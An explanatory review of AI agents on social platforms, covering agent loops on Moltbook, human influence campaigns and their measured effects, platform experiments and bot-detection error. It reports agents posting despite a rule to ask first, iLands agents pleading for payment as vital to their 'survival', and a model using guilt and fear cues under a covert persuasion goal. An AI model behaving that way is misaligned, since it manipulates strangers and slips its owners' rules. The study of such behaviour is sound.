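# AI agents on social media platforms and their capacity to manipulate opinion and relationships

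## What the concern is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read, decide and act over many steps without a person prompting each one. Agents can now hold accounts on social platforms, where they read feeds, post, reply and send private messages. The concern is that these accounts could change what people believe and whom they trust, whether or not anyone intends it, and on a scale that would be too expensive with human operators. Covert influence on social media is older than language models, and people have long used false identities (sockpuppets) and accounts run wholly or partly by software (social bots) for it. It is still unclear how much agents add to these methods.

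### How an agent runs an account

Suppose a person installs an agent on a rented server, gives it an account, writes half a page about its personality, tells it to "be active", and leaves it running while they sleep.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, published the files for a set-up very close to this one. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, using the open-source framework OpenClaw. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes. The software loaded a personality file, a file of working rules and a checklist, and the model worked down the checklist. It looked at its notifications and answered comments on its own posts. It fetched the 25 newest posts and commented on three of them, solving a garbled arithmetic puzzle each time to get the comment published. It upvoted what it found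 interesting and followed accounts it had upvoted several times. If it had something to add, it wrote a post of its own. Then it saved the time of its visit to a file and stopped until the next timer. Each agent went through roughly 400 sessions.

The agent makes every choice in that list the same way. The program puts the files, the feed and the recent history into the model's input, the model produces text, and the program carries out part of that text as commands. The model's weights do not change between visits, so anything an agent carries over has to be stored as text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw's memory as plain files, with a running log for each day and a separate file for long-term facts and preferences. In practice, carrying that memory over between sessions was fairly unreliable.

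The loop requires only a key to the platform's interface, a connection to a model, some storage and permission to run commands, but many owners grant much more. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that many accounts on the forum belonged to people's personal assistants, which had access to inboxes, calendars and files, and that anyone who hijacks such an agent may gain the same access.

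The half page about personality affects how an agent behaves. Wilson and colleagues kept the model and the checklist the same and changed only the personality file, which moved the average contribution from 9 words to 261. They ran one agent per personality, so these figures describe only a handful of accounts. The file for an agent named Mirror included the line "People reveal their real thinking when they feel heard" and an instruction to use people's own words back at them. This is a workable method for winning a stranger's confidence, though Mirror was written as a friendly character.

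### What "untrained" means

Every agent of this kind runs on a heavily trained model, so people who worry about "untrained" agents rarely mean systems without machine learning. They may mean any of three different things.

Some language models have no safety training, or someone has removed it. A model first learns to continue text from an enormous sample of human writing. Its developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Anyone with a copy of an open model can skip or undo that second stage, which leaves a model that imitates the writing it learned from. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this writing contains plenty of manipulation, for instance in novels.

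More often the model has had safety training, but for a different job. A chat assistant typically deals with one person who opened the conversation, knows that a machine is answering and wants help. On a social platform, the agent addresses strangers who asked for nothing and may take it for a person. The owner's instructions seldom fill this gap. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that none of the files an OpenClaw owner can edit requires any statement of the agent's content preferences. The default rules that Wilson and colleagues reproduce require the agent to ask before it posts anything in public, but their checklist requires it to comment in every session. The agents commented despite this conflict.

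Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed Moltbook for 40 days and found that agents carried out the steps on their checklist but ignored softer guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until the platform added it to the checklist. So a rule can exist and still have no effect. A *loosely instructed agent* is one that has neither been trained for its social setting nor been given usable rules about what it may do there. This is the most useful sense of "untrained".

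The word can also refer to a system that keeps learning from users' reactions. Recommenders, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, do this when developers keep retraining them on clicks and viewing time. Such a system has too much training of the wrong kind, because manipulating users may be one way to get clicks. Ordinary OpenClaw agents do not learn like this, although memory makes the distinction slightly less clear. An agent that records which of its posts drew replies can change its behavior without retraining, and one with write access to its personality file can rewrite its own character. Wilson and colleagues did not give their agents that access because earlier agents had drifted.

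### Where the harm could come from

An operator may want to manipulate people, as in the familiar case of an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. The newest imagined form is the AI swarm, in which many AI-run accounts keep distinct personas and adjust to one another to pursue one aim.

Another operator may only want a lively account but state the goal badly. The instruction "Be active" doesn't mention being honest or not annoying other people, which the operator presumably cares about too. An instruction or reward that leaves out something the operator cares about is a misspecified goal, and an agent can do harm by pursuing it well. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, likewise separates bad actors from everyday users who spread falsehoods through their agents without malice.

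In a small case from September 2026, an agent on iLands, a platform for AI characters, approached the AI researcher Toby Walsh about a US$20 portrait and described the payment as vital to its survival (Mint, *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration*, 2026). Agents on iLands start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and pay for their own computing from that balance, according to a post by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, which Smith (2026) reproduced after at least six of the agents had written to him. At the average spending of 230 tokens a day, the balance lasts about two to six weeks. Tang also says that an agent that runs out of tokens enters a *recoverable* rest, so the plea was at best overblown. A rule that agents must earn the tokens they use may have been enough to prompt it, without anyone at iLands asking for it.

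A platform may also deploy agents, because it makes money from activity on the site. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that inauthentic accounts can inflate the engagement figures (replies, likes, shares, time spent) that bring in revenue, and that users often cannot tell these accounts from real ones. Moltbook partly fits this case. Owners run their own agents there, but the agents fetch their checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes, and the platform has urged them in its instructions to "be the friend who shows up". Editing the checklist therefore changes the behaviour of a great many accounts at once.

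A user often can't tell from the text alone which of these sources sent a message, because any of them could send the same one, but the remedy depends on the source. Deleting accounts is a sensible response to a hostile operator, while a careless operator mostly needs better default rules. Deletion is harder to rely on when a platform runs the agents itself to increase engagement, because the platform would have to delete its own accounts.

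### Manipulation, persuasion and intent

*Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its source or aim, or by bypassing a person's judgement. Suppose an agent posts accident figures to win residents' support for a new bus lane. It is persuading by argument if it states that it is an AI working for the bus company, but manipulating if it poses as "a mother of two from Mill Road", even though every figure is true. An undeclared agent that posts a soup recipe is not manipulating anyone, because the recipe's usefulness doesn't depend on who posted it.

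*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person can examine and reject. It also separates process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as often hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotional weaknesses to bypass deliberation.

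Researchers disagree about how much hiddenness should matter in defining manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because a person who sees the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since people commonly regard it as manipulative even though its target may see exactly what is going on. The objection seems right, and the iLands plea is another example, since those agents can openly identify themselves as AI and still work on a stranger's pity. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement covers such cases, but it makes the test vaguer. Graphic smoking warnings, for instance, also work on emotion, yet few people would call them manipulation without hesitating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that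 researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Intent is even harder to establish, because many definitions of manipulation between people require that the manipulator means to do it, and it is unclear whether software means anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists alternatives: the designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effects, a test that resembles negligence. These differ for the agent instructed to "be active". Its developer wanted a helpful assistant, its owner wanted a busy account, and perhaps neither wanted a lonely stranger to grow attached to it.

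Carroll and colleagues look for intent in the system itself, without making any claim about its inner life. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One test they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. An agent that reads the replies to its own posts has alternatives and can observe results. Foresight is harder to establish, because any picture of the world a language model has is implicit and investigators cannot inspect it directly. But a definition of manipulation without intent would be too broad, since it would include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident.

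*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gets around this problem by treating manipulation as indifference. Someone manipulates if they choose a means of influence for its effect, without caring whether it gives people reasons, even if they do not wish to deceive or injure anyone. This looks like the most workable account for loosely instructed agents because it covers an owner who wants replies and does not mind how the agent gets them. The question of blame can then be argued separately.

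There is also some evidence that a system can use manipulative means without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of moving people towards one side of a policy question. When the model was explicitly told to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. When it was given only the goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% still did. Another language model counted the cues. The researchers supplied the goal, so the result concerns the model's choice of means and provides little evidence about where goals come from.

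### Four claims about what is new

Warnings about AI agents rest on four claimed properties that would distinguish them from scripted bots and from people using sockpuppet accounts, and each of these claims needs to be tested.

Agent accounts reportedly cost very little. Tang puts 1,000 iLands tokens at roughly one dollar of computing, or about 23 cents a day for the average agent, and Tran reports that 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook traced back to only 17,000 people. But people won't necessarily believe a cheap account, so the low cost matters only if wages, rather than a lack of attention or credibility, limited earlier operations.

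Unlike a script, which repeats itself, an agent might also adapt to each person. Agents can certainly vary their text, but it is less clear whether this makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results on how much personal tailoring adds.

Persistence is the claim that an agent can stay in a community around the clock for months and build on what it remembers. Any script can stay online, so only the memory is new. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents with patchy memory, which is evidence against the claim. That evidence dates from early 2026, when the software was changing quickly, so it may soon be out of date.

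The remaining claim is that agents can coordinate. Simple bots coordinate too, but they can be detected because they are so similar. Agents with different voices could promote the same position and produce *synthetic consensus*, a false impression that many independent people agree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm by a combination of properties more than by its scale, and adds that no one has yet proven wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms. The combination does seem to matter most, because human operators already adapt, remember and coordinate, and scripts are already cheap to run.

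### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that a system has an incentive to manipulate under stated assumptions, but not that it acts on that incentive, since it may lack the data or the ability to find a manipulative strategy.

Simulation lets researchers rerun a whole network with one thing changed. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had language-model agents debate a proposition across five network structures, with ten runs for each configuration. They found that the spread of opinion depended substantially on the model used. This result is informative about populations of those models, but it is also a reason not to treat simulated agents as stand-ins for people.

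Experiments with human participants can establish cause. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either to talk with a model or to read static cards, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the conversation. However, the participants were recruited from crowd-working sites and had agreed to the chat, and some of them discussed invented food supplements. Participants in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution in applying the results to a social media feed full of strangers.

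Observational studies can cover many real accounts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 6.7 million comments. Such studies show what accounts did but much less about why, because the personality files are on owners' private machines and, as Tran stresses, an apparent agent may be a hijacked one or a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues learned more about the reasons than most because Moltbook changed its instructions six times during their study, so they could compare behaviour before and after. Effects on the people who read such posts are harder to study, and Pierri finds that there is a lack of reliable methods for measuring the societal impact of AI-generated misinformation.

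A case report shows that something has happened at least once. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and ethics at New York University, received more than 50 messages from iLands agents in one week, according to Mint. No one can tell from his inbox how many other people got such messages, or how many of them paid.

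## Human-run manipulation on social media and its measured effects

Researchers have measured the effects of a few covert campaigns run by people. The results give some idea of whether those campaigns were limited by labor costs, which cheap AI agents would reduce, or by something else.

### How people run a covert campaign

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Its employees posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Automated accounts were also active during the election. The US indictment of the company in February 2018 describes departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation, and day and night shifts to match American time zones. By July 2016, more than 80 employees worked on the US audience. The wider project, which also targeted audiences in Russia and elsewhere,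 had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million by that September. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports that activity dropped on public holidays in Russia.

Russia's Internet Research Agency put much of its work into making sockpuppets believable. Some accounts spent months behaving like politically engaged Americans and gained real influence in online communities, according to earlier research quoted in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019). The paper also cites a count of more than 57,000 Twitter posts, 2,400 Facebook posts and 2,600 Instagram posts by the agency in 2016. Much of this material dealt with divisive subjects such as police brutality.

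The agency also bought advertisements. *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (2018) examines 3,517 of its Facebook ads from 2015 to 2017, over half of them from 2016. Views and clicks rose almost tenfold around the election and peaked again in February 2017, after Donald Trump took office.

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, relies less on developed characters and more on volume. Its operators imitate the websites of real news outlets and spread the material through ads and disposable accounts. According to US documents summarised by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of Russia's Presidential Administration, led the campaign and Russian technology companies carried it out. Internal files later leaked from one of these companies, the Social Design Agency. Citing these files, CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, reports that the campaign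 aimed to raise support for the far-right AfD, lower support for the Greens and make Germans anxious about the future.

The execution was often poor. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a Brussels-based organisation that investigates disinformation, found ads in French aimed at Germans, clumsy translations from Russian, and polls whose results did not add up to 100%. By late 2024, according to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operators were flooding the company's platforms with ads that had only a few words over an image, with no link and no attempt to build an audience. Meta says it usually blocks these before anyone sees them. According to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), however, the Social Design Agency had exploited Meta's advertising system since 2022 and spread propaganda widely across Europe. The two reports cover partly different periods, and Meta is assessing its own defences,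 so its claim needs some caution.

Other operators build a following before they post about politics. Meta describes a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, that targeted audiences in France and seven African countries. It used false profiles, some apparently bought from account farms. The network first ran patriotic ads with no political content to attract genuine followers, then put political posts into their feeds. It spent roughly $21,400 on advertising, and about 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. Every network in Meta's report used generative AI somewhere, but this method doesn't depend on it.

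The Chinese state's domestic social media operation mostly tries to distract people rather than persuade them. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analyzed leaked emails from a district propaganda office, which contained more than 43,000 fabricated posts. Government employees had written nearly all of them. They rarely argued with critics or even mentioned controversial subjects. Instead, they praised China and its revolutionary history, often in bursts when protest seemed possible. King and colleagues estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year, though that figure extrapolates a long way from one district. Because the operation aims to distract, a survey of political attitudes would be a poor test of its effect.

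### What exposure to the IRA did

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether the Russian posts worked, using eight months of Twitter data from 2016. The researchers had survey answers from 1,496 Americans who also shared their account names. They collected every post by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and searched the posts for accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign operations. They compared each person's views in April with that person's views just before the election.

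In the last month of the campaign, an average of about four Russian posts a day appeared in a respondent's timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Few people followed the Russian accounts, and by election day 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users.

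Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The estimated relationships with attitudes were around 0.05 standard deviations. For all but one of 18 attitude measures, the researchers could reject a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence that any relationship was small, rather than just a failure to detect one.

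The result on voting is less decisive. The observed exposure lowered the vote for Trump by a best estimate of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win, although he won Michigan by only about 0.2. The top of the interval is as large as the margins that decided the election. The study's results make a big effect very unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one that would have mattered. The better argument against even a small effect is that the posts mainly reached people who already strongly supported Trump and so had little room to move towards him.

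Bail and colleagues reached a similar result with data from late 2017. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November, and identified those who had interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys. Interactions included liking or retweeting an account's post, following an account, and having a friend who mentioned one. The study found no significant change in any of its six outcomes, which covered feelings about the other party, political ideology and which political accounts a person followed.

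That comparison included only 44 people who interacted with the agency's accounts for the first time during the month. By then, Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. Bail and colleagues partly addressed both problems by using older survey data on a single question, self-reported ideology, from between 2016 and 2018. They again found no significant effect, this time with 213 exposed people. Even among people who interacted with the agency's accounts, those interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets on average.

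Both teams studied only Twitter. For ethical reasons, neither randomly assigned people to see Russian posts, and neither could tell which posts people read. They also didn't measure some possible effects. The IRA may have drawn activists to rallies, for which Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence, or changed what journalists and candidates talked about. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays* cites a working paper which found that users contacted by the agency's bots changed how often they tweeted and in what tone, although that finding is correlational.

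A campaign can also affect people once it is discovered. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which fed doubts about whether elections were legitimate. A Lawfare podcast with Thomas Rid, who wrote about the leaked Doppelganger files, describes the same loop, in which belief in a huge threat helps to create a significant one. This is plausible but hard to test, and it means that exaggerating the power of AI agents could itself do harm.

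### An experiment in which opinions moved

Despite the null results, a newer experiment provides evidence that foreign political content on social media can persuade people. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a working copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some participants' feeds contained real videos by pro-China influencers, others contained videos from Chinese state media, and the rest had only non-political clips. Four in five participants could skip videos, as on TikTok, and the others had to watch everything.

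The influencers' videos made people more favourable towards China and improved their views of its culture, economy and political system. State media videos made people less favourable, which the researchers had not expected. Participants watched both kinds of video for about equally long, so attention doesn't seem to explain the difference. Incerti and colleagues think both the messenger and the message mattered. The most effective influencer videos were generally positive ones about how advanced the Chinese economy is.

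The survey came straight after the viewing, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Participants also knew in advance that they might see Chinese government content, which may have made them warier of anything that looked official. It is not clear that these influencers were manipulating anyone, because the researchers classified accounts by what they posted, without needing proof that a government had paid for it. Some influencers may post because they like China or for the money, since the researchers estimated that a typical one could earn $400–800 a month from the videos.

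Everyone in the influencer group had the videos put into their feed, whereas most Twitter users in 2016 saw almost nothing from the IRA in a given week. Pro-China influencers also appear fairly rarely in real TikTok feeds. Reaching people who don't already agree, through a source they don't dismiss, may be harder than making the material persuasive.

### What platforms can do to their own users

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer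 positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations.

The study drew a strong reaction despite its small effect. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, which many readers found absurd because nobody accepting those terms would have expected an experiment on their emotions. Cornell University, which had ties to two of the researchers, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had conducted it. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and users' inability to opt out. The study counts as manipulation regardless of the size of its effect because Facebook hid the influence from users.

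The voter turnout experiments were more open, as users could see that Facebook was encouraging them to vote. The first, run by Robert Bond and colleagues on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, included 61 million users. Most saw a message that included pictures of friends who had said they had voted, and others saw a plain reminder with information about polling places. According to *Social networks and voter turnout*, users who saw the pictures were 2.08% more likely to report voting than those who saw the plain reminder. The difference in public voting records was 0.39%, which suggests that studies relying only on self-reports can be misleading.

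Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). They matched about 15 million Facebook users to voting records and compared those assigned to the full treatment with the 1% assigned to none of it. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the second. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44).

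An effect that small can still produce a lot of votes. There were 14.5 million matched people in the treated group, and the voting records covered about 40% of registered voters in the country. The calculation is therefore

0.0024 × 14,500,000 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 87,000,

which Jones and colleagues round to 90,000 additional voters. The same arithmetic at the two ends of the interval gives about 11,000 and 160,000, so the true number is quite uncertain. They also found that each close friend who received the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by about 0.1 points. With around five close friends per person, this adds another 180,000 votes. Messages in the feed about friends who had voted produced no such spillover.

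Tiny effects sometimes matter at scale, as this example is often used to argue, but only when three conditions hold together. First, the message has to reach nearly everyone, as Facebook's banner did and the IRA's tweets did not. Second, the small changes have to add up to something. A vote is all or nothing, so a rise of 0.24 points means that about one person in 400 voted who otherwise would not have. A change of one word in a thousand might mean that a few people became noticeably sadder, or only that a great many people wrote slightly differently, and it is impossible to tell which from the average. Third, the changes have to go in the same direction. Extra turnout among supporters of both parties largely cancels out in the result, unless someone shows the message mainly to one side, which a platform could do easily but an outside operator would find harder.

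The turnout experiments also show that the studies with null results could have missed a small effect. Even with this very large sample, the effect was indistinguishable from zero before the adjustment for past voting. A survey of 1,496 people is far too small to detect an effect of that size on voting.

### What takedown counts can show

Platforms also publish counts of the networks they remove. Meta's figures cover "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. By August 2026 it had traced such networks to 81 countries, led by Russia with 53 networks, Iran with 41 and China with 14. The networks had targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France. Meta's security page gives a broader total of more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total also includes cyber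 espionage and organised harassment, so the figures are not comparable.

These counts show that covert campaigns are common and come from many places, but they are much less useful for ranking countries or tracking trends. A rise in takedowns may reflect more campaigns or just better detection, and nobody can count the networks that Meta missed. Attribution is also uncertain, as the freelancers in France and Spain illustrate. The count of 14 networks for China excludes the distraction posts because those appear on Chinese websites.

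The number of accounts in a network is also a weak guide to its reach. Meta removed 35 accounts run from Iran that posed as American activists, students and designers. The ones on Instagram had about 79,400 followers. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria had 88 accounts and about 500 Instagram followers. Another, from Russia, spent $6,400 on ads and invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", but gained only about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram. Follower counts are a weak measure too, since some followers may be fake and others may never read the posts, and none of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind.

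### Whether the fears are overstated

Some researchers conclude from this record that the alarm about online misinformation has gone too far. In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi (2023) object that researchers often treat views and shares as evidence of belief. Felix Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) extend the case to AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* They argue that demand limits the spread of false stories more than supply does, because people who want such stories can already find plenty and everyone else will ignore the extra ones that AI produces. They also expect that making false stories higher in quality or tailoring them to individuals will have little effect.

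Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2024) reply in *Misinformation Poses a Bigger Threat to Democracy Than You Might Think*. They point to vaccine refusal and the false belief that the 2020 US election was stolen, and think it unreasonable to dismiss such harms just because no one can run a clean experiment on them. Some psychological research supports them. The review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments on "belief echoes", in which a false claim continues to shape people's attitudes after they have accepted that it is false. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites a review which found that repeated exposure to unsubstantiated claims makes people more credulous. Altay and his colleagues would ask how often this happens outside a study, which neither finding shows.

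Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated that posts fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as flagged posts. The unflagged posts were often accurate but misleading, and far more people saw them. Outright falsehoods can therefore have a small total effect even when misleading material has a large one. Counting only falsehoods would also miss manipulation that relies on true statements.

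The argument from demand seems strong for articles and videos, which people can scroll past. It is weaker for accounts that reply to people or message them privately, because these reach people who weren't looking for them. It also has little bearing on influence between friends, which produced most of the extra votes in the Facebook experiments. The IRA's employees could hold only a limited number of conversations at once. An agent's operator has no such limit, but would still have to get people to care about the account.

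## Counting and detecting social bots

Researchers were counting social bots on Twitter (now X) long before language models could write a convincing post, but their counts vary widely. Among followers of German political parties, the same method gave a bot share of about 10% in 2017 and 52% in 2019, and researchers who checked a sample from the 2019 list by hand found no bots. Much of the problem comes from how researchers decide that an account is a bot.

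### How a classifier scores an account

Outsiders can't see who or what operates an account, so they must infer it from public traces. Many researchers have done this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two groups apart. The most popular is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University built and first released as BotOrNot. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works.

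The program fetches up to 200 of an account's recent posts and up to 100 posts that mention it. From these it computes 1,150 numbers, or features. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the gaps between posts, their wording and emotional tone, and the account's network, meaning who retweets and mentions whom and how tightly those accounts are connected. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. To count bots, one must then choose a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot.

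The original training examples were about 15,000 accounts that earlier researchers had caught with honeypots (decoy accounts that attract spammers) and 16,000 human accounts. On accounts of the same type, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Varol and colleagues then recruited volunteers to help judge whether 3,000 newer accounts were bots, and the AUC on these fell to 0.85. Pairs of judges agreed on only 75% of the accounts they both examined, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

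### Early estimates of bots and their influence

Varol and colleagues ran the classifier on about 14 million active English-language accounts, collected over three months from October 2015, and estimated that 9–15% were bots. Training on the honeypot accounts gave 9% and training on the hand-labelled ones gave up to 15%, so the range reflects the choice of training data rather than a margin of error. Twitter had put the share at 5–8.5% in 2014.

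Varol and colleagues thought that even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could fool human labellers. The figure could also easily be too high. They estimated that the original model classified 86% of active accounts correctly, but if 15% of accounts are bots, classifying every account as human would be correct 85% of the time. Retraining on both sets of labels improved the model.

Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara estimated that social bots published 19% of tweets during the 2016 US presidential election, according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, followed 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. Botometer classed only 6% of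 a random sample of the accounts as bots, but these accounts had posted 31% of the links. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned people with large followings. One account sent Donald Trump the same false claim about illegal votes 19 times. People retweeted links to these articles about as readily when bots posted them as when other people did.

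Shao and colleagues concluded that curbing bots might be an effective way to reduce misinformation. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) reached a different conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online*, which examined about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017 that spread stories fact-checkers had rated. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots sped up true and false stories equally, so they could not account for the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of it, since the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen. Aral told MIT News that the result made behavioural remedies more important, whereas a problem caused only by bots would need a technological solution.

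Both findings could be correct, because bots could add a lot of traffic to unreliable articles while people remain the reason that false stories spread faster than true ones. Shao and colleagues also point out that Vosoughi and colleagues studied only stories that fact-checkers had picked, and left out bots that reshare links from human accounts. But Shao and colleagues' own comparison was with articles by fact-checking organisations, which are not typical of true news.

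Research on networks raises more doubts about bots' influence. Sandra González-Bailón and Manlio De Domenico found in 2021 that bots were less central than verified accounts during contentious political events. *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023) calls the evidence for this tentative. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on bots and other machines in social life, bots approaching humans made up 19% of interactions on Twitter and humans approaching bots only 3%. The review still credits bots with considerable influence, partly because they target well-connected people. Targeting is weaker evidence of influence than a change in what those people think or post.

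### Why a good classifier can still miscount

Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots and that a tool catches 90% of them and clears 95% of humans. Out of 10,000 accounts, it flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans (*false positives*). Only about 49% of the 925 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who counted the flags would report that 9.25% of accounts are bots, nearly twice the true share.

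Changing the threshold changes both kinds of error. The error rates below are also invented, and the number of bots is always 500.

| Threshold | Bots caught | Humans cleared | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 85% | 1,910 | 25% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 925 | 49% |
| High | 60% | 99% | 395 | 76% |

With a different threshold, the reported share of bots falls from 19% to 4%, although nothing about the platform has changed. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call this circular reasoning, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

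This objection goes slightly too far, because a researcher who knows the tool's error rates can correct the count. If *s* is the share of bots that the tool catches, *q* the share of humans it wrongly flags and *f* the share of all accounts it flags, then the true share of bots is

p = (f − q) ÷ (s − q).

In the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the correct share of bots. But the result depends heavily on *q*. If the tool wrongly flags 9% of humans in this group instead of 5%, the same 925 flags give an estimate of only 0.3% bots. The correction therefore works only if the tool's error rates have been measured on the group being studied, not just on its original test data.

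### Testing Botometer on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested how much Botometer's errors vary. They used it to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The sample included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly declared themselves as such, and the people and bots that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. Most of these accounts should have been easy to classify. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used.

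Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots, so it would have reported a bot share of about 5% when the true share was 15%. When the sample contained only German politicians and the self-declared bots, just 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. Scores also changed over time, and 27% of the main group of self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once during the three months. A researcher who repeated a study a week later could get a noticeably different list of flagged accounts.

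Gallwitz and Kreil tested the tool on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018 it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged 0.4% of them, perhaps because its makers had added them to the training data, but it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

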